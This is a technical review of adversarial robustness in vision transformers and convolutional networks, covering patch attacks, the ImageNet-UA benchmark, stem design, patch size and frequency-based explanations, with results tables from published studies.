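In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. Each token then collects the values of the others, giving most weight to tokens whose keys have a large dot product with its own query. The softmax function makes these weights sum to 1, so one well-matched key can take almost all the weight. A patch that covers a single token gives the attacker control of that token's key. If the queries lie close together and away from the keys, moving this one key towards the queries makes it the best match for most tokens. Large learned parameters in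 the layer amplify small changes. In the first layer of a trained ViT-B, the matrix that compares queries with keys had a largest singular value (its maximum stretching factor) of about 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. Where the softmax is nearly saturated, small changes to the input hardly alter the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that passes through these weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. PGD therefore treats the weights almost as constants. Their remedy was to add a term to the attacker's loss that measures similarity before the softmax. For one attention layer with $n$ tokens, it is

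$$L_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j \cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q_j$ is the query of token $j$, $k_{i^*}$ is the key of the patched token, and $d$ is the dimension of each vector. Maximising this term draws every token's attention to the patch. A variant uses only the query of the class token, from which ViT makes its prediction.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested networks with standard training on 1,000 ImageNet images, placing a 16×16 patch in the top-left corner of each. Adding momentum to PGD, so that each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, made the attack stronger.

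| Network, ordinary training | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | With momentum and class-token term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | Not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |

Under the strongest attack on each network, ResNet-50 classified about half of the images correctly, while ViT-B got almost none right. But most of ViT-B's drop in accuracy came before the attackers added the attention term. Croce and Hein later reduced DeiT-B's accuracy from 13.1% to 0% without an attention term, using a better general-purpose attack that combined APGD with a loss based on the margin between the correct class and its closest rival.

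The fixed corner position also makes ResNet-50 look more robust than it is. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the centre could harm a convolutional network more. When Croce and Hein let the attacker choose the position for each image, accuracy fell to 1.2% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, 0.0% for DeiT-S and 4.1% for XCiT-S. Attention may make a network more vulnerable to a distant patch, but networks with and without attention lose almost all their accuracy when the attacker can choose the position.

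After ℓ∞ adversarial training, the order reverses, with DeiT-S at 21.4% and ResNet-50 at 14.5%. There is some evidence that this training also weakens the single-token effect. Patches that exactly covered one token produced much higher losses than patches that straddled four on the ordinarily trained DeiT-S, but this difference disappeared on the adversarially trained version. Croce and Hein's attack did not target the attention weights, so DeiT-S's 21.4% may be an overestimate.

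### Texture patches and realistic patches

Bai and colleagues had earlier found the opposite order for ordinarily trained networks. Their attack placed up to four patches from a fixed dictionary of textures on each image, covering at most 10% of it. Under this attack, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of images correctly and ResNet-50 19.7%, though the two were equally accurate on clean images.

They suspected the cause was the strong augmentation in DeiT-S's training recipe, which ResNet-50's lacked. CutMix, one of these augmentations, pastes a rectangle from one image into another, rather like a patch attack. The table shows the results of adding the same augmentations to ResNet-50's training.

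| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Clean | Texture patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| RandAugment (random distortions) | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| MixUp (blended images) | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |

DeiT-S's apparent advantage over ResNet-50 against patch attacks came from its data augmentation. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix alone closed the gap. With both CutMix and RandAugment, ResNet-50 passed DeiT-S, and it stayed ahead by 5.6 points when the attacker could use ten patches.

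These accuracies also show that the texture attack is weak. An ordinarily trained DeiT-S classified almost half of the images correctly when the texture attack covered up to 10% of each image, but it classified none correctly when Croce and Hein's optimised patch covered 0.5%. Bai and colleagues left out adversarially trained networks because ordinary ones already had some robustness to the texture attack.

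Pretraining also seems to matter, even when the architecture barely changes. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned four versions of ViT-B to tell images of people from other images. They optimised patches with simulated creases, like those in printed clothing, to make the networks miss the people. The patches succeeded on 40.04% of images of people against a network described as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and on 66.40% against one described as pretrained on ImageNet. Against the two networks pretrained without labels, they succeeded on 99.97% for DINO and 65.17% for its successor, DINOv3.

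Cools and colleagues take the results as evidence that larger pretraining datasets improve robustness. That is plausible, but the number of steps used to optimise each patch also varied, from 3,024 to 5,328, and the most resistant network faced the patch optimised for the fewest steps. The patches were also large, at 30% to 60% of the image size, and the study did not compare them with random patches, so they may just have hidden some people. The study included no adversarially trained networks or convolutional classifiers. It shows that ordinary ViTs can be vulnerable to such patches, but provides little evidence on whether they are more vulnerable than ResNets.

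### How ImageNet-UA builds and scores attacks

Patch and pixel attacks are only a small part of what an attacker could do. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that the tested networks were not trained on. A much larger version followed in 2023.

Each attack in the 2023 version is a differentiable function $A$ that takes an image $x$ and a set of adjustable numbers $\delta$:

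$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The limit ε applies to $\delta$, not to the change in the pixels. In the snow attack, for example, $\delta$ sets the brightness of individual snowflakes, and in the elastic attack it sets how far each pixel moves. PGD searches for the most damaging $\delta$, just as it searches for pixel changes in an ℓ∞ attack.

Eight of the 19 attacks count towards the main score. Besides snow and elastic, they are JPEG (changes to the image's compressed form), wood (rings like wood grain), glitch (shifted colour bands), kaleidoscope (coloured polygons), pixel (uneven pixelation) and Gabor (patterned noise). Optimising $\delta$ instead of choosing it at random reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 55.2% to 1.6%.

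The two versions handle attack strength differently. For the 2019 version, the team doubled the distortion size until even a network trained against that attack fell below a threshold accuracy. This produced six sizes, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$, for each attack. The score of a network $f$ against attack $A$ compares it with networks trained for that attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,f)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

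Acc is the network's accuracy, and ATA is the accuracy reached by adversarial training against $A$. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one trained against the attack. The overall score is the mean over six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor.

The simpler 2023 score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over the eight main attacks, each at one medium distortion size. To check that the images were still recognisable at this distortion size, Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label them. The raters correctly labelled 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the attacked ones, but only 80.2% of those altered by the glitch attack. UA2 doesn't divide by what adversarial training can achieve, so its values are much lower than the 2019 scores and can't be compared with them directly.

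### The effect of the training radius

An experiment in the 2019 version held the architecture fixed, training ResNet-50s on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks with different maximum radii. Raising the maximum from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the mean score on the six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

This is norm overfitting caused by the radius alone. It probably occurs only at large radii, because both scores rose together up to 4/255. In the 2023 version, which used all 1,000 classes and different attacks, a ResNet-50's UA2 score rose from 6.4% after training at 2/255 to 7.9% at 4/255 and 10.0% at 8/255, the largest radius tested. Comparisons between architectures therefore need to use the same radius, and a ranking found at one radius may not hold at another.

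The training norm also affects UA2. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks of radius 5 had a UA2 of 13.9%, about four points higher than the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

### ImageNet-UA results by architecture

The 2023 results include an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B that are useful to compare. Both were trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and their accuracies are within about a point of each other on clean images (76.1% and 76.8%) and under ℓ∞ PGD (58.0% and 57.1%). The table compares them with the much smaller ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, which scores 54.5% on clean images and 38.9% under ℓ∞ PGD.

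| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 6.9 | 39.0 | 52.6 |
| Elastic | 11.8 | 23.8 | 26.3 |
| Wood | 23.9 | 47.9 | 47.2 |
| Glitch | 14.4 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Pixel | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Snow | 15.6 | 30.2 | 27.1 |
| Gabor | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| Mean (UA2) | 10.0 | 22.3 | 25.8 |

ViT-B does better than ConvNeXt-B on six of the eight attacks, but its overall lead is only 3.5 points and would fall to two points without the JPEG attack. JPEG is arguably the least novel of the eight. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 scored 39.7% on it and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%, so accuracy on this attack seems to correlate with ℓ2 robustness. ViT-B's large lead on JPEG may therefore reflect its advantage in ℓ2 robustness.

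ResNet-50 has a far lower UA2 score than ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, but its size and low clean accuracy make it a poor test of convolution. ConvNeXt-B is also convolutional, and its score is much closer to ViT-B's. The larger difference is again between ResNet and the newer designs.

Differences in pretraining and size make it harder to compare architectures among ordinarily trained networks. Swin-B scored 15.2%. The original ConvNeXt of about the same size scored 9.7%, but ConvNeXt V2, which adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, scored 14.9%. A larger ConvNeXt V2 scored 19.2%. Every ℓ∞ accuracy that Kaufmann and colleagues report for these networks is 0%, so a network can gain some robustness to unusual attacks without adversarial training.

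DINOv2, a large ViT pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, has the highest UA2 score in the published table, 27.7%. It beat the adversarially trained ViT-B without any adversarial training, but its score may be inflated. Under plain PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, DINOv2 had 15.3% robust accuracy, which fell to 0.0% under two versions of APGD. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% in the same test. ImageNet-UA uses plain PGD to optimise its attacks, so stronger optimisation might lower DINOv2's score much more than those of adversarially trained networks.

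### Common corruptions

Noise, blur and bad weather also fall outside the three norms, but no attacker optimises them. Ordinarily trained transformers are clearly more robust to them than ResNets. Bai and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 75 corruptions to the test images and gives an error score on which lower is better. DeiT-S scored 48.0 and ResNet-50 scored 57.9. A better training recipe didn't close the gap, as it had with texture patches. The best one they found for ResNet-50 lowered its score only to 52.3. DeiT-S also kept its advantage with longer training, scoring 42.8 against 45.8 for a ResNet-101 of almost equal clean accuracy.

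The results differ for adversarially trained networks. When Liu and colleagues tested theirs on corrupted images, the convolutional networks led on CIFAR-10-C, but the ranking was mixed on the corrupted version of Imagenette. The convolutional networks probably led on CIFAR-10-C partly because they were more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and corrupted images are much closer to clean images than to images produced by an optimised attack.

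The same networks did worst, on average, under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, so a ranking by robustness to corruptions can be nearly the reverse of one by robustness to unseen attacks. Training can also improve one kind of robustness while worsening the other within a single architecture. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255 raised ResNet-50's UA2 score from 1.6% to 10.0% but also raised its ImageNet-C error from 76.7 to 85.1. AugMix, which augments training data by mixing several distorted copies of each image, reduced the ImageNet-C error to 65.7 but raised UA2 only to 3.5%.

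## Replacing the first layer, patch size and activation function

ConvNeXt has no attention, yet after ℓ∞ adversarial training it withstands unseen attacks much better than ResNet. Differences in training recipe explain some of this. To find out which parts of the architecture explain the rest, researchers have changed one component at a time, retrained the network and attacked it again. Changes to the stem, the network's input stage, have the largest effect on robustness to attacks in unseen norms.

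### From ResNet-50 towards ConvNeXt

Croce and Hein repeated the steps that turned a ResNet into ConvNeXt, but with adversarial training. They trained each version on clean ImageNet images, then for 16 epochs against a one-step ℓ∞ attack of radius 4/255. They measured accuracy under APGD on 1,000 test images, using ℓ2 attacks of radius 2 to represent unseen attacks. With so few images, differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

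| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| Different number of blocks per stage | 62.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| Depthwise convolution and wider layers | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| Patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Patch stem, GELU, depthwise convolution and wider layers | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |

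The patch stem more than doubled ℓ2 accuracy and left ℓ∞ accuracy about the same. No other single change moved ℓ2 accuracy by much more than three points. The network had no attention, so a large improvement in an unseen norm doesn't require it.

The improvement also held after 100 epochs of training. Croce and Hein ran ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on the same networks they tested against pixel, patch and frame attacks. The retrained ResNet-50 scored 19.2% under ℓ2 attack and 3.9% under ℓ1, the modified version with the patch stem scored 34.3% and 11.2%, and DeiT-S scored 40.1% and 21.7%. The modified ResNet closed about 70% of the gap to DeiT-S under ℓ2 attack but only about 40% under ℓ1.

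In these longer runs, Croce and Hein had to use more than one attack step for the modified ResNet and for ConvNeXt-T. With a single step, both suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones.

### Activation functions and blocks

GELU improved accuracy more with the patch stem than with ResNet's own stem. With ResNet's own stem, it raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 3.1. With the patch stem, it raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 6.0 points and ℓ2 accuracy by 2.2.

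Other work supports the ℓ∞ gain. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with one-step attacks. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 30.6% with ReLU, 33.1% with GELU and 34.1% with SiLU, another smooth function. The gain may depend on the training recipe. They report that *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found smooth functions beat ReLU only when weight decay excluded the parameters of the normalisation layers.

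ConvNeXt also has fewer activation functions than ResNet, one per block instead of three. When Peng and colleagues removed two of the three from each ResNet-50 block, accuracy fell to an average of 24.8%. All their attacks were in the ℓ∞ norm, so these results don't show how the change affects accuracy against attacks in unseen norms.

The inverted bottleneck was one of two later steps towards ConvNeXt that sharply lowered ℓ2 accuracy in Croce and Hein's experiment. It gives a block more channels in the middle than at its ends, the reverse of a ResNet block. Adding it cut ℓ2 accuracy from 39.3% to 28.9% and ℓ∞ accuracy from 35.5% to 33.3%. The next step, which removed some activation and normalisation layers, brought ℓ2 accuracy back up to 37.0%, so the inverted bottleneck doesn't lower accuracy as much in every design. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) also found in *RobArch* that it harms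 ℓ∞ robustness, especially in the deeper stages.

The other was Layer Scale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor. It raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy from 36.5% to 37.9% but cut its ℓ2 accuracy from 36.7% to 29.5%. The finished ConvNeXt-T was 2.9 points more accurate under ℓ∞ attack than the ResNet-50 with a patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolution, but 8.7 points less accurate under ℓ2 attack.

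A designer who looked only at ℓ∞ accuracy would keep Layer Scale, but choosing changes this way can fail to improve robustness in other norms. RobArch's designers started from ResNet-50 and kept the changes that improved ℓ∞ robustness. Singh and colleagues then tested the networks in other norms. The largest, RobArch-L, has four times as many weights as RobArch-S and beat it by 4.8 points under ℓ∞ attack, but did slightly worse under ℓ2 (39.5% against 39.9%) and ℓ1 (14.7% against 15.5%).

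### Convolutional stems in ConvNeXt and ViT

A patch stem helped ResNet, but Singh and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and ViT do better without one. They replaced the patch stem with a series of small convolutional filters, each followed by a normalisation layer and GELU. For ConvNeXt-T they used two 3×3 filters with a stride of 2, which means each filter moves two pixels at a time and halves the resolution. ViT and isotropic ConvNeXt start from larger patches, so they needed four such filters. The new stems output the same resolution as the old ones and add at most 9% to the computation.

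The table shows how many percentage points each network gained from having a convolutional stem instead of a patch stem. All had clean pretraining, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs of adversarial training.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | +3.6 | +10.7 | +11.2 |
| ViT-S | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| InternImage-T | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
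| ConvNeXt-S | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ViT-M | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| ViT-B | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |

The first three networks gained about ten points in each unseen norm, whether or not they contained attention. The gains were much smaller in the largest networks, and the two larger ViTs lost some ℓ1 accuracy. InternImage is a convolutional network whose filters adjust their sampling positions to the image. It comes with a convolutional stem, and replacing that stem with a patch stem did little harm.

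Replacing the patch stem seems to matter most for networks whose robustness transfers poorly to begin with. The four networks that gained most had ℓ1 accuracies between 14.9% and 19.5% with patch stems, while the other four started between 23.7% and 33.1%.

For ConvNeXt-T, the benefit of a convolutional stem also depends on the training recipe. When the model trained from random weights, the stem added 11.3 points of robustness to ℓ2 attacks and 9.8 to ℓ1 attacks. With clean pretraining and only basic augmentation, it added nothing in ℓ2 and 0.8 points in ℓ1. Heavy augmentation restored the gap because it improved robustness in the unseen norms only for the version with the convolutional stem. ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt gained from the convolutional stem under every recipe.

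### Three different stems

A patch stem beats a convolutional stem in ResNet, but the opposite holds in ConvNeXt and ViT. Part of this conflict comes from terminology, because ResNet's convolutional stem is very different from the ones Singh and colleagues designed. ResNet-50 starts with a large 7×7 filter, then applies max-pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood.

The drawing shows the three stems along one dimension of the image. Each row is one output position, and its bar covers the pixels that can affect it. In all three stems, neighbouring outputs are four pixels apart.

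```
ResNet stem (7×7 filter, stride 2; 3×3 max-pooling, stride 2)
   ███████████
       ███████████
           ███████████

Patch stem (4×4 filter, stride 4)
   ████
       ████
           ████

Convolutional stem for ConvNeXt-T (3×3 filter, stride 2, twice)
   ███████
       ███████
           ███████
```

The stems differ in filter size, overlap and how quickly they reduce the resolution. Singh and colleagues tried several combinations in ConvNeXt-T. "Area" is the region of the image that can affect one output.

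| Stem of ConvNeXt-T | Area | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, stride 4 (patch stem) | 4×4 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| 7×7, stride 4 | 7×7 | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 7×7, stride 4, then 3×3, stride 1 | 15×15 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| 7×7, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 11×11 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5×5, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 9×9 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 7×7 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

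Most of the gain from the two-layer stem appears only when its first filter shrinks from 7×7 to 5×5 and then 3×3. With a 7×7 first filter, the two-layer stem barely improves on the patch stem in ℓ2, so reducing the resolution in two steps isn't enough. Overlap alone doesn't explain the gain either. A single 7×7 filter with a stride of 4 covers the same area as two 3×3 filters and overlaps just as much, but its ℓ2 accuracy is 9.4 points lower and its ℓ1 accuracy 10.1 points lower.

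Some of the drop in ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy with a 7×7 filter could come from the starting weights. To save computation, Singh and colleagues gave each new stem random weights and attached it to an already trained network. When they instead trained the 5×5 and 3×3 versions fully on clean images first, the difference between the two became negligible. For the larger filters, they report only that ℓ∞ accuracy became similar, not whether ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy did.

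The same kind of test on ViT-S contradicts any general preference for small filters:

| Stem of ViT-S | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patches | 65.1 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Four 3×3 filters, stride 2 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
| Four 3×3 filters, stride 2, fewer channels | 64.8 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| Two 7×7 filters, stride 4 | 64.5 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 32.3 |

A stem with four 3×3 filters and one with two 7×7 filters both cover an area of 31×31 pixels. The large filters, which reduce the resolution faster, matched the small ones in ℓ2 accuracy and were five points better in ℓ1. Two other stems that start with a 7×7 filter and a stride of 4 reached 32.6% and 33.2% in ℓ1. Singh and colleagues chose the four small filters because they gave the best ℓ∞ accuracy.

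It is still unclear why ResNet-50's original stem does so poorly against ℓ2 attacks, where it was almost 19 points worse than the patch stem. The ConvNeXt-T stem with a 7×7 first filter has the same filter sizes, strides and area, but it roughly equalled the patch stem when tested in ConvNeXt-T. The obvious difference is that ResNet's stem has max-pooling where the ConvNeXt-T stem has a second filter.

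Max-pooling may reduce robustness because it passes on only the highest value in each neighbourhood, so an attacker who changes one pixel a lot can displace the values around it. The *RobArch* study found that removing only the max-pooling from ResNet-50 raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 30.4% to 32.9%, though the change also left the later layers with a finer grid.

The evidence from unseen norms is less direct. RobArch-S keeps a 7×7 filter in its stem but has no max-pooling. In Singh and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 39.9% under ℓ2 attack and 15.5% under ℓ1, compared with 18.9% and 3.8% for a ResNet-50 also trained with three attack steps. RobArch-S differs from ResNet-50 in other ways too, including its depth, its activation function and extra layers that rescale channels according to the whole image. In Croce and Hein's experiment, changing the number of blocks or switching to GELU had little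 effect on ResNet-50's accuracy under ℓ2 attack, so the stem seems a more likely cause than depth or activation function.

None of these experiments put two small filters in ResNet-50's stem and tested it against attacks in the unseen norms. *RobArch* shrank the stem's single filter to 5×5 and 3×3 while keeping the max-pooling, but training with one-step attacks collapsed and both networks scored below 1% under PGD. A fair test would need more attack steps during training.

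### Patch size

Patch size also affects how well robustness transfers, even in networks that keep all their attention layers. Liu and colleagues retrained PVTv2 and ViT on CIFAR-10 with three patch sizes each, using the same recipe and attacks as their main comparison. WideResNet from that comparison is included for reference.

| Network | Patch size | Clean | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 (PGD) | ℓ1 (PGD) | Worst case |
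|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 4 | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| PVTv2 | 2 | 83.80 | 44.04 | 32.49 | 39.63 | 31.16 |
| PVTv2 | 1 | 87.50 | 46.58 | 23.47 | 24.76 | 21.10 |
| WideResNet | None | 89.54 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| ViT | 8 | 72.39 | 35.04 | 32.74 | 42.61 | 30.72 |
| ViT | 4 | 78.76 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| ViT | 2 | 77.37 | 37.95 | 25.36 | 30.15 | 23.78 |

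With a patch size of 1, PVTv2 scores within about 2.5 points of WideResNet in every column. PVTv2 was the most robust of the 20 architectures in the main comparison, but with this patch size it becomes a typical case of norm overfitting. It still has its attention layers, so attention alone can't prevent norm overfitting.

Underfitting may account for part of the change in PVTv2, since the versions with larger patches are less accurate on clean images and under ℓ∞ attack. It doesn't explain the last step for ViT, where reducing the patch size from 4 to 2 left ℓ∞ accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered clean accuracy, but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 5.5 points and ℓ1 accuracy by 9.1. The ℓ1 figures come from plain PGD and may be too high, but the ℓ2 figures show the same trend.

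Liu and colleagues suggest that with smaller patches, each pixel interacts more with its close neighbours, so the network becomes local, like a convolutional network, and fits the texture of the training attack. This is hard to reconcile with ViT's results, because ViT's attention is global at any patch size. Patch size does change the number of positions and how much of the image each one summarises. For a CIFAR-10 image, PVTv2 starts with 64 positions at a patch size of 4 and 1,024 at a patch size of 1.

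### The dimensionality-reduction conjecture

Croce and Hein offered an explanation for why the patch stem improved ResNet-50's ℓ2 accuracy. They conjectured that it acts as a kind of dimensionality reduction, because it works on separate groups of pixels. For a perturbation $x$ with $d$ values,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times its ℓ∞ norm, where $d$ is the number of input values, so the two norms can differ less when $d$ is small. This factor is about 388 for a whole ImageNet image and about 6.9 for one 4×4 patch, which has 48 colour values. If the stem effectively reduces $d$, weights that withstand ℓ∞ perturbations should also do well against ℓ2 perturbations.

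The conjecture is hard to take literally, because the stem doesn't reduce the number of values. ResNet-50's stem produces 64 channels on a 56×56 grid, or 200,704 values, more than the 150,528 in the image, and a patch stem with 64 channels produces the same number. The reduction would have to be in the number of colour values that affect each output, which is 48 with the patch stem and 363 with ResNet's own.

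The inequality also doesn't account for the radii. Within one 4×4 patch, a perturbation that respects the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.11. An ℓ2 attack with a radius of 2 can concentrate its whole perturbation in that patch, making it about 18 times as long. So even though the patch has only 48 dimensions, the ℓ2 attack can perturb it far more than any attack used in training.

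The later experiments fit the conjecture poorly. Transfer to ℓ2 improved by almost ten points when two 3×3 filters replaced the first layer of ConvNeXt-T. Under the conjecture it should have got worse, because each output then depends on 147 colour values instead of 48 and neighbouring outputs share pixels. ViT-S also improved when overlapping areas of 31×31 pixels replaced separate 16×16 patches. A single 7×7 filter with a stride of 4 also makes the patches in ConvNeXt-T overlap, and it did not reduce ℓ2 robustness.

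The patch-size results fit a looser version better, in which transfer improves when the stem leaves fewer positions. It can't explain the results of the stem swaps, which keep the number of positions the same. Singh and colleagues' study, which Croce and Hein also co-authored, describes the reason for the convolutional stem's effect on ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness as an open question.

### Overlap and aliasing

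Peng and colleagues instead attribute the greater robustness of convolutional stems to overlapping filters and a slower reduction in resolution. They gave ResNet-50 a 4×4 filter and varied only its stride. As the stride fell from 4 to 1, increasing the overlap between filter positions, ℓ∞ accuracy rose steadily from 31.7% to 33.2%. The best conventional stem, which replaced max-pooling with a later reduction in resolution, scored 33.1%.

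These differences are probably real, since repeated runs of the baseline varied by only about 0.15 points. But they are small and concern only the norm used in training. The explanation also fails to predict accuracy under unseen norms in ConvNeXt-T, where adding overlap to a single filter had almost no effect on ℓ2 accuracy.

Aliasing is another possible explanation. When a network keeps only every fourth position of an image, stripes finer than about eight pixels per cycle can turn into false coarse patterns unless a filter blurs them first. An attacker could use this to make a fine pattern look like a large feature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, changed network layers to reduce aliasing and combined this with adversarial training. The combination improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks over adversarial training alone, with little or no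 loss of robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. ConvNeXt-T had similar results with its new stem.

Other evidence links aliasing to robustness more loosely. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites an earlier finding that robust networks show less aliasing where they reduce resolution. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that aliasing increases when one-step training fails through catastrophic overfitting. Neither observation establishes the direction of causation.

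Singh and colleagues didn't measure aliasing in their stems, and their results don't follow the order one would expect if aliasing explained them. A patch stem reduces the resolution abruptly, yet it greatly improved ResNet-50's ℓ2 accuracy. In ViT-S, the stems that reduced the resolution fastest, apart from the patch stem, had the highest ℓ1 accuracy. Aliasing might still explain the ViT-S results, because large filters can blur more than small ones, but then the 7×7 filter should have helped ConvNeXt-T more than the 3×3 filter did.

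## Replacing attention with convolution

The stem and patch size affect how well robustness transfers with or without attention, but attention itself may also add protection. Liu and colleagues argue that it does, because a network that relates every part of the image to every other is harder to overfit to one attack, while convolution tends to fit the local texture of the training perturbations. Other researchers add that attention smooths out the fine patterns that many attacks depend on.

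The obvious test is to replace attention with another operation, repeat the adversarial training, and attack the network in norms it wasn't trained against. Several experiments come close to this, and most find that attention makes little difference. The evidence for smoothing comes mainly from networks without adversarial training.

### Smoothing and high frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and noise. A low-pass filter, such as a blur, weakens the high frequencies.

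Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so each attention layer computes weighted averages. Averages vary less than the values that go into them, so the layer tends to blur its input. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that the matrix of attention weights is a low-pass filter, whatever the queries and keys. Convolution weights can be negative, so a convolution can also sharpen differences between neighbours.

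Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, looked for this effect in networks with ordinary training. They measured the strength of high frequencies relative to low ones after each layer. ViT's attention layers nearly always weakened the high frequencies, except early in the network, while the fully connected layers in between strengthened them again. ResNet amplified high frequencies overall. When they added random noise in one frequency band at a time, high-frequency noise hurt ResNet most and low-frequency noise hurt ViT most.

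Attention's smoothing could matter for ℓ1 attacks, because a change to a single pixel spreads evenly over all frequencies, most of which are high. But ViT's attention layers average over patches, not pixels. A fine pattern that repeats identically in every patch changes all the tokens in the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025) finds that convolutions with large filters also act as low-pass filters, and ConvNeXt's filters are 7×7, compared with 3×3 in most of ResNet.

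Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested the explanation with attacks instead of random noise. They generated ℓ∞ perturbations with PGD for public ImageNet networks that had not been adversarially trained, and kept only the low or only the high frequencies of each. The table shows accuracy at a radius of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

| Network, ordinary training | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
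|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 59.8 | 40.4 |
| ViT-B | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 75.8 | 3.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

The two plain ViTs withstand high-frequency perturbations far better than the others. But T2T-ViT, a transformer that merges neighbouring tokens step by step before its main blocks, does as badly as ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues suggest that the merging layers help the network learn edges and lines, which are easy to attack. If so, the 14 attention blocks that follow don't remove this weakness. The two plain ViTs were also pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, unlike the other networks in the table. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, warns that early robustness claims often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

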